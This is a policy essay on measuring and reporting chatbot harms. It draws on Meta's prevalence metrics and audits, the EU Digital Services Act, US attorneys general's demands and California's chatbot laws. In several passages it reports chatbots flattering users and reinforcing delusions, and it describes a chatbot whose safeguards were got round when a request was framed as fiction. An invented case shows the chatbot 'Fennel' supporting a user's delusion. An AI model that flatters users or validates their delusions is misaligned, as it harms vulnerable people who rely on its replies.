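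The law would also have to prevent companies from using the confidential system to withhold evidence. If everything in a report became secret, a developer facing a lawsuit could submit its most damaging records and then refuse to hand them over. The protection should therefore cover the report and its author's identity, but not the underlying conversations, classifier scores and internal messages, which courts and regulators could still demand.

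## Prevalence figures and audits of social media companies

Most of the evidence of harm on social media, as with chatbots, is on a company's own servers, so outsiders can't readily examine it as they can the wreckage of a car crash. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021, has published estimates of harmful content since 2018 and later hired an accounting firm to check them. Trials in 2026 then revealed some measurements that its staff had made but the company had not published.

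### Sampling what people see

The simplest figure for a social media company to publish is the number of posts it removes, but that number can rise while the problem gets worse. Suppose users post 10 million abusive comments in one quarter and the company removes 9 million. In the next quarter they post 20 million and it removes 15 million. Removals rise by two-thirds, but abusive comments left up rise from 1 million to 5 million.

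In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook found 95.9% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. This "proactive rate" is easy to mistake for the share of all hate speech that Facebook removed. A company that removed only one hateful post in a hundred would score 100% if it found all of those posts before users reported them.

Prevalence avoids both problems. Meta defines it as the estimated number of views of rule-breaking content divided by the estimated number of all views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that the metric counts views because hate speech that a million people see in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech that ten people see in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

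Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes how the company measures prevalence. Meta draws a sample of views, and at least two reviewers decide whether each one showed content that broke the rules. A third reviewer settles any disagreement. The sample includes content that no filter flagged and no user reported, so the estimate can count violations the company missed. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, though not every language. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%".

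Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the first estimate for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views. The estimate fell to 0.02% to 0.03% by the end of 2021. According to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence* (2020), the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected that the 2020 report still didn't reveal how many posts users had flagged or whether Facebook had acted on them. Twitter and YouTube published nothing comparable at the time. Meta still publishes its enforcement report, now twice a year, whereas OpenAI has published its estimates of users in distress once.

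#### Sampling chatbot conversations

Sampling could also correct a count of a classifier's flags for false alarms, at a manageable cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples risky content more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling. The following example shows how that could work for a million conversations, of which a classifier has flagged 2,000.

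| | Conversations | Sampled and read | Real cases found | Conversations each case represents | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 5,000 | 1 | about 200 | about 200 |

The estimate is 1,000 real cases, or 0.1%, while counting the flags would have given 0.2%. A worse classifier would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. The estimate's main weakness is its reliance on the single case in the second row, which could, with 95% confidence, represent anything from five cases to about 1,100. The developer should therefore publish the range as well as the estimate.

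In the 2026 system, a language model does the labelling, and the system's designers test the model on examples with known answers. This is cheaper than paying reviewers, but it can reintroduce false alarms. If the model wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the unflagged conversations, it would add about five false cases to the sample, which would add about 1,000 to the estimate. With so few conversations involved, people could check each one.

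### Harm that breaks no rule

Prevalence figures count only content that breaks the company's rules. A stream of photographs of very thin models may make a 14-year-old feel worse about her body, but if the photographs break no rule, they are not counted.

The metric also assumes that harm is proportional to views, as Meta's *Prevalence* acknowledges. A thousand people who each see one post about self-harm contribute as much to prevalence as one person who sees a thousand such posts. Most people would worry more about the second case. Its chatbot equivalent is a user who spends every night discussing one delusion.

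### Asking users instead

Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, returned as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. His team helped create a survey called BEEF, which asked users about their bad experiences, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. According to The Record, about 238,000 users responded.

Slides by Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe a survey to which the company invited a random sample of Instagram users in summer 2021. Each respondent was given five experiences, chosen at random from a list of 22, and said whether each had happened in the past seven days, earlier or never. Those who reported any recent experiences then answered questions about one of them, including how often it had happened, how long they felt bad and whether they felt supported by Instagram.

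Some results have close equivalents among the prevalence figures that Meta published for Instagram in the last quarter of 2021, and others have none.

| Experience in the past seven days | Respondents who reported it | Closest published prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Saw hostility over race, religion or identity | 26% of under-16s | Hate speech, 0.02% to 0.03% of views |
| Saw someone being bullied | 31.1% of those aged 22 to 26 | Bullying and harassment, 0.05% to 0.06% of views |
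| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | More than a fifth of under-16s | None |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% of under-16s | None |

Much of the gap in the first two rows could come from comparing a share of views with a share of people. If 0.025% of views contain hate speech, someone who sees 1,000 posts in a week has a 22% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. The 1,000 is invented and hate speech isn't spread evenly, so this doesn't show that the two figures agree, only that a tiny share of views can mean a bad experience for a large share of people. The last two rows are harder to excuse, because the public had no figure at all for experiences that were common among children.

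According to afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), apparently a repost of a news article, a Meta spokesman objected that the survey was worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances, and the company had revised the initial figures down. The objection about definitions is partly fair, since two teenagers could answer differently about the same message. But a strict definition would have made the question less useful for finding out what upset people.

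In the survey, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one of the experiences they were asked about. This figure is easy to quote, but it is the survey's least useful result. The full list of 22 experiences included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash, so the figure is a poor measure of harm. It also understates how many people had any of the 22 experiences, because nobody answered questions about more than five. Age was the last question, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it, so the results for children leave out those who gave up earlier.

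Some of the survey's respondents belonged to a "holdout" group, which had not received recent changes to Instagram. The researchers compared them with other users to test whether the changes had helped. Users who had the changes were less likely to report disturbing images but more likely to worry about their privacy. A chatbot developer could likewise keep a small group of users on an earlier version and ask both groups about sleep, friendships and regretted decisions, which conversation logs seldom record.

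Surveys would be worse at detecting sycophancy. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones, so many users would not report flattery as a bad experience. Someone with a delusion may also not recognise that anything is wrong.

### What came out in court

Béjar told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Meta "was grading its own homework", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. He was also a witness in New Mexico's child-safety trial against Meta, which began in February 2026. In March the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and set a penalty of $375 million.

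In August the judge ruled on the rest of the case. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) finds Meta's prevalence figures insufficient to disclose the risks to young users or to correct the company's misrepresentations. The figures were also hard to find, because Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of the website that contained them and users did not see them when they signed up.

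Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems". That is true of the removal figures but a little unfair to the prevalence figures, because the random sample includes content that Meta's systems failed to detect. The better criticism is that reviewers look only for content that breaks Meta's rules. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. The prevalence figures could not have included these teenagers, because using Instagram too much is not against the rules.

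The court found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, and that other social media companies were also partly responsible. It based these findings on health surveys, internal documents and expert testimony.

The judgment also discusses Meta's reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that reach the state's investigators. The investigators' commander testified that most of these reports are "junk tips", and that officers need a warrant to read about 75% of them because nobody at Meta has reviewed the contents. A chatbot developer that forwarded every flag to a regulator could cause the same problem.

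In a separate case in September 2026, a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive. Nine concerned the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and others concerned hate speech, violence and misinformation (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). The jury counted almost 44 million violations, based on the estimated audience for each statement. The penalty was $25 billion (PBS News, 2026, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*), or about $570 per violation. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

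Penalties of that size give companies a strong reason to be truthful about safety, but also a reason to publish less, because a company can't mislead anyone with a figure it never releases. Compulsory publication would stop companies from withholding figures for this reason.

### What EY examined

In 2018, Facebook set up a panel of experts in statistics, criminology and other fields to assess its metrics publicly, which was the company's first outside review. In August 2020 it promised a full independent audit. It chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022 (updates to Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*).

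EY examined claims by Meta's management that the company had effective controls over how it prepared its enforcement report and that it had calculated the figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria. The controls included computing each metric at least twice, with separate programs, and comparing the results. EY concluded that management's claims were fairly stated in all material respects. It gave "reasonable assurance", the same level as in an audit of a company's annual accounts, which is high but not a guarantee.

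In its letter, EY gives no opinion on Meta's rules or on how the company identified and labelled content that broke them. EY also warns that different but acceptable measurement methods can produce materially different results.

An audit that excludes labelling can miss a large undercount. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 views and label 30 as hate speech, for a prevalence of 0.03%. An accountant can confirm that the company drew the sample properly, counted 30 labels and divided correctly. The accountant's opinion would be the same if the reviewers had been instructed to ignore coded slurs, which appeared in another 300 views.

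Changes in labelling affect the published figures. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes the company as saying this was largely due to better reviewer training and changes to how reviewers worked. If better training raised the figures, earlier ones may have been too low, including those that EY had approved.

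OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same kind of assurance for this estimate would confirm that the classifier had flagged that share of users, but not that those users were in crisis. This choice also arises in California's rules on auditors for chatbots. A developer could commission a much broader assignment than EY's.

| Question about a chatbot metric | How an outside body could test it | Did EY test the equivalent at Meta? |
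|---|---|---|
| Did the developer calculate the figure as described? | Recalculate it from the stored labels | Yes |
| Are the labels right under the developer's definitions? | Have independent clinicians label a random sample | No |
| Do the definitions cover what harms people? | Compare the figure with surveys, complaints and medical records | No |
| Did the chatbot contribute to the harm? | Compare people randomly given different versions | No |

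Accountants are well qualified to answer the first question, but the others require clinicians, survey researchers and statisticians. The last two also require data beyond the logs.

A settlement that Meta reached with most American states in August 2026 gives an auditor more independence. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who can take concerns directly to the committee. The auditor would have access to staff, raw data and internal messages, and the public would get summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But the auditor checks whether Meta applies the agreed measures, such as a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, so Meta could pass every check even if the measures didn't help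 teenagers.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits check whether these services have complied with the Act, which requires them to assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them.

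The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It must provide access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. In the year before the audit, the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and another auditor must take over after ten years.

The main conflict of interest remains under these rules, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to be too harsh. Oxford researchers Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in 2021 that platforms could capture their auditors in this way. Financial audits have the same problem, but accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue or a debt. The Act doesn't specify how much risk to teenagers' mental health is acceptable, or which metric would show it, so auditors have to rely partly on benchmarks the company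 supplies.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms met most but not all of their obligations. An overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and one failed obligation is enough to make it negative, so readers need the detailed findings. A company must respond to the auditor's recommendations and can remove confidential information before it publishes the report.

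The Act also gives outside researchers access to platform data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data under Article 40(4) to study systemic risks. Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers use data that is already publicly accessible on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

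### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it doesn't, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

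It is unclear how far these duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, which include many of the most worrying ones. For example, a person who tells ChatGPT that life isn't worth living may never trigger a search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that the designation doesn't appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, but also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. However, the risk assessment must cover "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one.

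That reading seems sensible because the same model writes the answers whether or not it has searched, and a user can go from asking about train times to expressing despair in one conversation. If the Commission took the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT ranks news sources but could leave out how it responds to someone in crisis.

OpenAI's first risk assessment is due by January 2027, but the Act lets companies delay publishing their assessments until after the audit. Since the first audit can take place up to a year after the duties begin, the public may not see the assessment or the audit report before early 2028. The Act does not require OpenAI to publish the prevalence of distress among its users, but an auditor could still ask how the company had assessed risks to mental health without a current estimate of that figure.

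Access to public data will be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because conversations are private. Approved researchers could ask for more under Article 40(4), such as the error rates of the classifier behind the 0.15% estimate, or the results of a random sample that clinicians had labelled. The researchers wouldn't necessarily need to read anyone's conversations, so such a request should be easier to reconcile with privacy. OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. If the Commission takes the narrow view of the designation, OpenAI could also argue that the data falls outside the Act.

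## The attorneys general's letter and other proposals for what a report should contain

American officials have mostly had to ask AI companies for data, while the Digital Services Act lets European regulators and researchers demand some of it. On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025), including those of the District of Columbia and American Samoa, sent 13 AI companies 16 requests, many about disclosure. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under the state's consumer-protection laws.

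The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and makers of companion chatbots such as Nomi AI. The letter cited deaths, hospital stays and other harms that news reports and lawsuits had linked to chatbots. It warned the companies that they might already be breaking state laws on defective products and deceptive practices. It asked them to commit to its requests by 16 January 2026 but could not compel them to.

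### What the letter asks for

The requests that concern disclosure are specific about what companies should do, but each leaves out something a company would need to know.

| Request | What the letter leaves open |
|---|---|
| Log incidents and fixes publicly | What counts as an incident |
| Publish response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs | When the clock starts |
| Publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy | Which categories and denominator to use |
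| Tell users who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs | How to identify them |
| Release safety test results before launch | Which tests, and how long before |
| Submit to independent audits that regulators can review | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Let outsiders test models before release and publish without approval | Who gets access |
| Recall a product if the company can't stem dangerous outputs | How many such outputs justify a recall |
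| Publish a protocol for alerting police, parents or mental-health professionals | Where to set the threshold |

Regulators could read the audits, but only the outside tests could be published without the company's approval. When OpenAI received the last request, two months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it had already banned the attacker's first account without telling the police.

The letter's definitions make the public log hard to keep. It defines a "delusional" output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which includes every hallucination. A company that took this literally would have to log each wrong date. The definition of sycophancy is much narrower and describes a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". Anthropic found Claude to be sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, which might not meet that definition.

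Whether a company meets the 24-hour target also depends on how it measures its response time. OpenAI changed the instructions of its sycophantic GPT-4o update soon after recognising the problem, so it arguably met the target, but some users had already been using the faulty model for three days. If response time is measured from detection, a company could improve its record by looking for problems less often. Companies should therefore publish the time from release as well as from detection. They should also publish their slowest cases as well as their typical one, because a company that fixes nine incidents in six hours each and a tenth in 40 days has a median response time of six hours.

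Georgetown Law published a similar list five weeks before the letter, and several of the letter's requests repeat that list's wording almost exactly. The letter left out some of the more demanding items, such as naming who authorised each release and publishing internal research on whether memory and long sessions make a model more sycophantic. The most important omission is a call for public databases of AI failures. Without a shared database, each company would keep its own log in its own format, and the logs would be hard to compare.

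### Notifying users

The request to notify exposed users resembles data breach laws. Every American state requires companies to tell people if someone has stolen certain kinds of their personal information. In California, the notice must explain what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do.

Georgetown Law's list refers to a precedent, the "Flo notice". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that the maker of the period-tracking app Flo had promised to keep users' health information private but shared it with companies including Facebook and Google. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to tell the affected users. Although the sharing had gone on for more than two years, the company could still notify everyone who had used the app in that period.

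Chatbot failures fit this model to different degrees.

| | Stolen data | Faulty update | False answer given to many people | Months of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Usually known | Known | In the logs | No clear start |
| Who was affected | Owners of the stolen records | Everyone who received the update | Everyone who got that answer | Depends on a classifier |
| What they can do | Change passwords, watch their accounts | Recheck advice from those days | Correct the mistake | Unclear |

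Notifying users would work best when a chatbot has given a specific false answer. A developer whose chatbot gave people the wrong tax deadline could send them the correct date. After a faulty update, the developer knows who received it but not who was harmed. OpenAI could have told everyone who used the GPT-4o update to reconsider any big decision they had discussed with it that weekend. Most recipients would have ignored the message, but it might have helped someone who was about to stop taking their medicine.

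Slow sycophancy is much harder to handle by notifying users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and has seriously misled 10,000 of them over several months. A classifier that catches 80% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 8,000 correct notices and about 100,000 mistaken ones. A mistaken notice about someone's grip on reality could be frightening, not just a nuisance like one about a stolen password. A correct notice could also backfire, since a person who believes that powerful companies are trying to silence them might take it as proof.

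Georgetown Law wants notices to include specific examples. Quoting from users' own conversations would let them judge whether the notice is right, which partly solves the problem of false alarms. But the developer should show such a notice only inside the account, because anyone who shares the user's computer could read an email about their marriage or suicidal thoughts.

### Recalling a chatbot

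For recalls, the letter cites a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles dangerous toys, heaters and other household goods. A company that learns its product may have a dangerous defect must normally tell the commission within 24 hours. In a recall, the company stops selling the product, warns the public, and offers a repair, replacement or refund.

The hard part of a recall is getting the product back from its owners. In 2017 the commission estimated that owners had returned or fixed only about 6% of the recalled products they had. A recall is much easier for a chatbot developer, because the model runs on its own servers and it can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

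This advantage disappears if the developer has let people download the model, as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have done with some of theirs. The developer can stop offering the file but can't delete copies people already have. A recall also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If a chatbot's memory contains a note that the user has discovered a conspiracy, the replacement model may read that note and continue as if it were true. The developer would need to check stored memories as well as the model.

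Withdrawing a chatbot can also upset people who depend on it, in a way that recalling a household appliance usually doesn't. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. For companion chatbots in particular, a recall plan should include some warning and a way to reach human help, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

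The letter asks for a recall if a company "cannot stem" dangerous outputs, but every chatbot produces some. Georgetown Law has more useful questions for companies, including which products a company has withdrawn in the past two years, what number or severity of incidents led to each withdrawal, and how long the company took to act after identifying the problem. A company could go further and publish its threshold in advance, for example by committing to withdraw any update that doubles the rate of bad replies in conversations about self-harm. The company would then find it harder to explain away a bad result after launch.

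### Replies and lawsuits

Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and that Microsoft declined to comment. The letter asked companies to email their replies to four state officials, so nothing required anyone to make them public. This was odd for a campaign about disclosure. The attorneys general could easily have published a table showing which companies had accepted which requests.

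In June 2026, attorneys general subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. One subject of the subpoena was "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. The subpoena also covered user engagement, health data, and activities related to minors and seniors, among other subjects. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that the coalition had 42 members.

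Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that month. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate lawsuits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it tests the chatbot adequately. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

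OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous. Neither side can settle in public whether it is safer without the kind of dated incident log that the letter requested.

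California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Neither California's attorney general nor Arizona's had signed the December 2025 letter.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that it would not otherwise publish, but they inform the public slowly. Instagram's 2021 survey of users' bad experiences became public years later as a court exhibit. A lawsuit also focuses on what the company did wrong, so it may reveal little about failures that were nobody's fault but could happen again elsewhere.

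### Forms for AI incidents

Neither the letter nor Georgetown Law's list includes a form for reporting an incident. Two broader proposals from early 2025 set out what a report should contain. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* has 29 criteria and is meant to let countries collect comparable information. *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes the elements a compulsory report should have. The AI Incident Database already collects reports and has its own form.

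| | OECD framework | CSET proposal | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Description, date, supporting material | Type of incident, context and circumstances | Date, description, links to published reports |
| Harm | Type, severity, people affected | Type, severity, people and organisations affected | Parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed |
| AI system | Model, data, task, industry | Technical data | Alleged developer and deployer |

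The database relies on published reports, mostly news stories, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. If chatbots contributed to 10 deaths and 1,000 hospital stays in a year, and the press covered one in five of the deaths but one in 500 of the hospital stays, the database would contain two of each. A reader might conclude that half of all serious cases were fatal, when the true share was about 1%. Reporters also seldom know which version of a model someone was using.

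All three forms have to work for self-driving cars, hiring software and medical scanners as well as chatbots. A submitter could describe a long conversation in the free text, but researchers can't easily count what people put there. A chatbot report needs at least five additional fields:

- **Model version.** The name of the product doesn't identify the model that replied.
- **Length of conversation.** OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.
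- **Memory settings.** The report should also include any saved notes that the chatbot used.
- **Warnings shown.** The report should include crisis referrals and reminders to take a break, and what the user did next.
- **Age band.** It should also state whether the user declared their age, the developer estimated it or someone checked it.

### A sample report

In this invented case, a 29-year-old man has been talking to a chatbot called Fennel. On 4 May his sister writes to the developer. She reports that he went into a psychiatric hospital three days earlier, convinced that train timetables contained messages for him. She says Fennel had agreed with him, and she gives the email address he used for his account.

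| Field | Within a day | Within a month | Only after an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Sister reports a hospital stay from 1 May | Hospital confirms it, with his consent | Whether he was ill before he used Fennel |
| Model version | 3.2 until 14 April, then 3.3 | Whether his account was in an A/B test | Whether 3.3 supports delusions more often than 3.2 |
| Length of conversations | 61 in six weeks, the longest nine hours | His use rose sharply on 16 April | Whether safeguards weakened in the longest ones |
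| Memory settings | On | A note about timetables, saved on 18 April, fed into 40 later conversations | Whether memory made similar cases worse |
| Warnings shown | Two break reminders, no crisis referral | He dismissed both within seconds | Whether other warnings would work better |
| Age band | Adult, by his own account | Hospital confirms it | Nothing further |
| Classifier flags | Three, with no human review | All three fell just below the threshold for review | How many similar cases also fell below it |
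| Chatbot's replies | Nobody has read them yet | Fennel supported the belief in 31 of the 40 conversations | How likely it is that the replies contributed |

Everything in the first column except the sister's account comes from the developer's own records, so a one-day deadline is realistic for those fields unless she doesn't know which email address he used. The developer should be able to file the report with gaps and fill them in later.

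The second column depends more on other people. If the man refuses to let the hospital speak to the developer, the event stays unconfirmed. The developer can still read the conversations if the law and its own terms allow it.

His use rose two days after version 3.3 arrived, which makes the update look like the cause. But he might equally have stopped sleeping that week and had more hours to fill. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing users randomly assigned to each version, but a single report can show that the comparison is worth making.

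The third column matters most for preventing another case, but it is also the one the company has the least reason to fill in. A regulator would need to set a date for a follow-up report and be able to ask for the evidence behind it.

### Objections

#### Privacy

The man's neighbours might recognise him from the full report, because it says he went into hospital on 1 May with a delusion about train timetables. The public version of the form could give only the month, an age band and the word "delusion". The regulator would keep the other details.

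The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 would require operators to let third parties report child-safety incidents and read other people's reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This would help parents find out whether other families had the same problem, but someone would have to remove identifying details from each report before it was published.

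#### Copycat misuse

Published accounts of a suicide can lead vulnerable people to imitate it, and published prompts can teach others how to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A public log doesn't need to include such accounts or prompts. An entry could read "gave dangerous information after the user described the request as fiction; fixed on 12 June", without the prompt or the method. Security researchers face a similar problem and often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

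Without a reporting system, the details of deaths now become public through lawsuits, which quote conversations at length, and journalists and officials repeat them. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 reprints part of a teenager's last exchange with ChatGPT. With a coded form, the public would learn more about how often such failures happen and much less about how any one person died.

#### Legal exposure

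Companies have good reason to fear that a public log would become evidence against them. The attorneys general asked for candour in the same letter in which they threatened legal action, and several signatories, including Iowa's and Idaho's attorneys general, have since sued OpenAI. A cautious lawyer would have advised all 13 companies to log only what they had to.

Staying silent about incidents gives a company limited protection, since the June subpoena demanded documents about sycophancy anyway. But a company that keeps no record of incidents has less to hand over, so companies still have an incentive not to keep one. A letter can't make reports compulsory, nor can it provide that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault, as the rules for medical devices do. The requests for a log and for complaint statistics would therefore need legislation to work well.

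#### Volume

Even if the duty covered only serious harm, companies might face a lot of work. If a developer received 2,000 credible complaints a month about deaths, hospital stays and similar harm, and each form took the two hours NHTSA allows for a car crash report, the forms would take 4,000 hours a month, or about 25 full-time staff. Reading weeks of conversation could easily take ten times as long, which would require 250 staff. OpenAI could afford that. A small company would struggle with the same number of complaints, but it would normally have far fewer users, and if it did receive that many, the harm would be a more serious problem than the reporting work.

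A company could report less serious cases as quarterly totals. It should still keep the individual records so that an auditor can check whether it has misclassified any serious cases.

### Bills in Congress

A week after the attorneys general wrote their letter, Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons sent letters to eight AI companies, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). The letter text published by the Office of Senator Katie Britt calls system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and asks companies to keep disclosing what they learn about users' safety after release. This continued disclosure is more important than the system cards because a system card, like a nutrition label, describes the product and not whether it harmed anyone.

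In September 2026 the same four senators introduced a transparency bill that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that TechNet, an industry trade group, supports federal transparency regulation, though a former FTC technologist warned that companies might be wary of letting the FTC write the details.

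The bills aimed at chatbots mostly regulate the product. One in the U.S. Senate (2025), which the Judiciary Committee sent to the full chamber in May 2026, would require chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. Another would require parental controls and restrict advertising to children, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators unveil bipartisan bill to safeguard children from AI chatbots*. Draft legislation in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 9 July, comes closer to regular reporting because it would require monthly risk assessments of chatbots. But a risk assessment is a judgement about what might go wrong, so a company could complete one every month without describing any actual incident.

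The proposals for compulsory reports focus on the most advanced models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a measure that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If such a law defined "incident" as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, it would not cover the case of the man in the sample report, even if Fennel ran on one of the most advanced models.

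The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska as states with proposals on public reporting. If several of these proposals pass with different definitions, a developer could have to report the same death on several forms, and researchers would have to work out that the reports describe one death.

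## California's two chatbot laws

California already has two laws of the kind most of those states are still considering. SB 243, from 2025, requires operators to report how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. SB 1119, from 2026, is mostly about children and requires risk assessments, a complaints channel and outside audits.

Both laws cover "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The exceptions include bots used only for customer service. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of a July draft, argues for including general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini because some users become intensely attached to them. The trade group TechNet objected and asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview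 meets a social need. The legislature narrowed the definition in other ways but kept general-purpose chatbots in it.

### The yearly count of crisis referrals

Since January 2026, operators have needed a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's health department, giving the number of referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols. The office will post data from these reports online.

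The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) limits the report to the items listed in the bill. This is probably meant to protect privacy, since the same sentence bans personal information about users. But it also excludes the number of users, so the state will publish a count without the figure needed to calculate a rate per user.

The law doesn't define precisely how to count referrals either. If a chatbot gives the same person a hotline number in ten replies, an operator could count one referral or ten. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so the choice could greatly change the reported total.

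It is also unclear whether operators should count referrals worldwide or only those to Californians. OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent comes to about 1.2 million people a week. If each received one referral a week, the worldwide total would be about 62 million a year. If 2% of them were in California (an invented share), the state total would be about 1.2 million. Comparing one company's worldwide figure with another's Californian figure would therefore be misleading.

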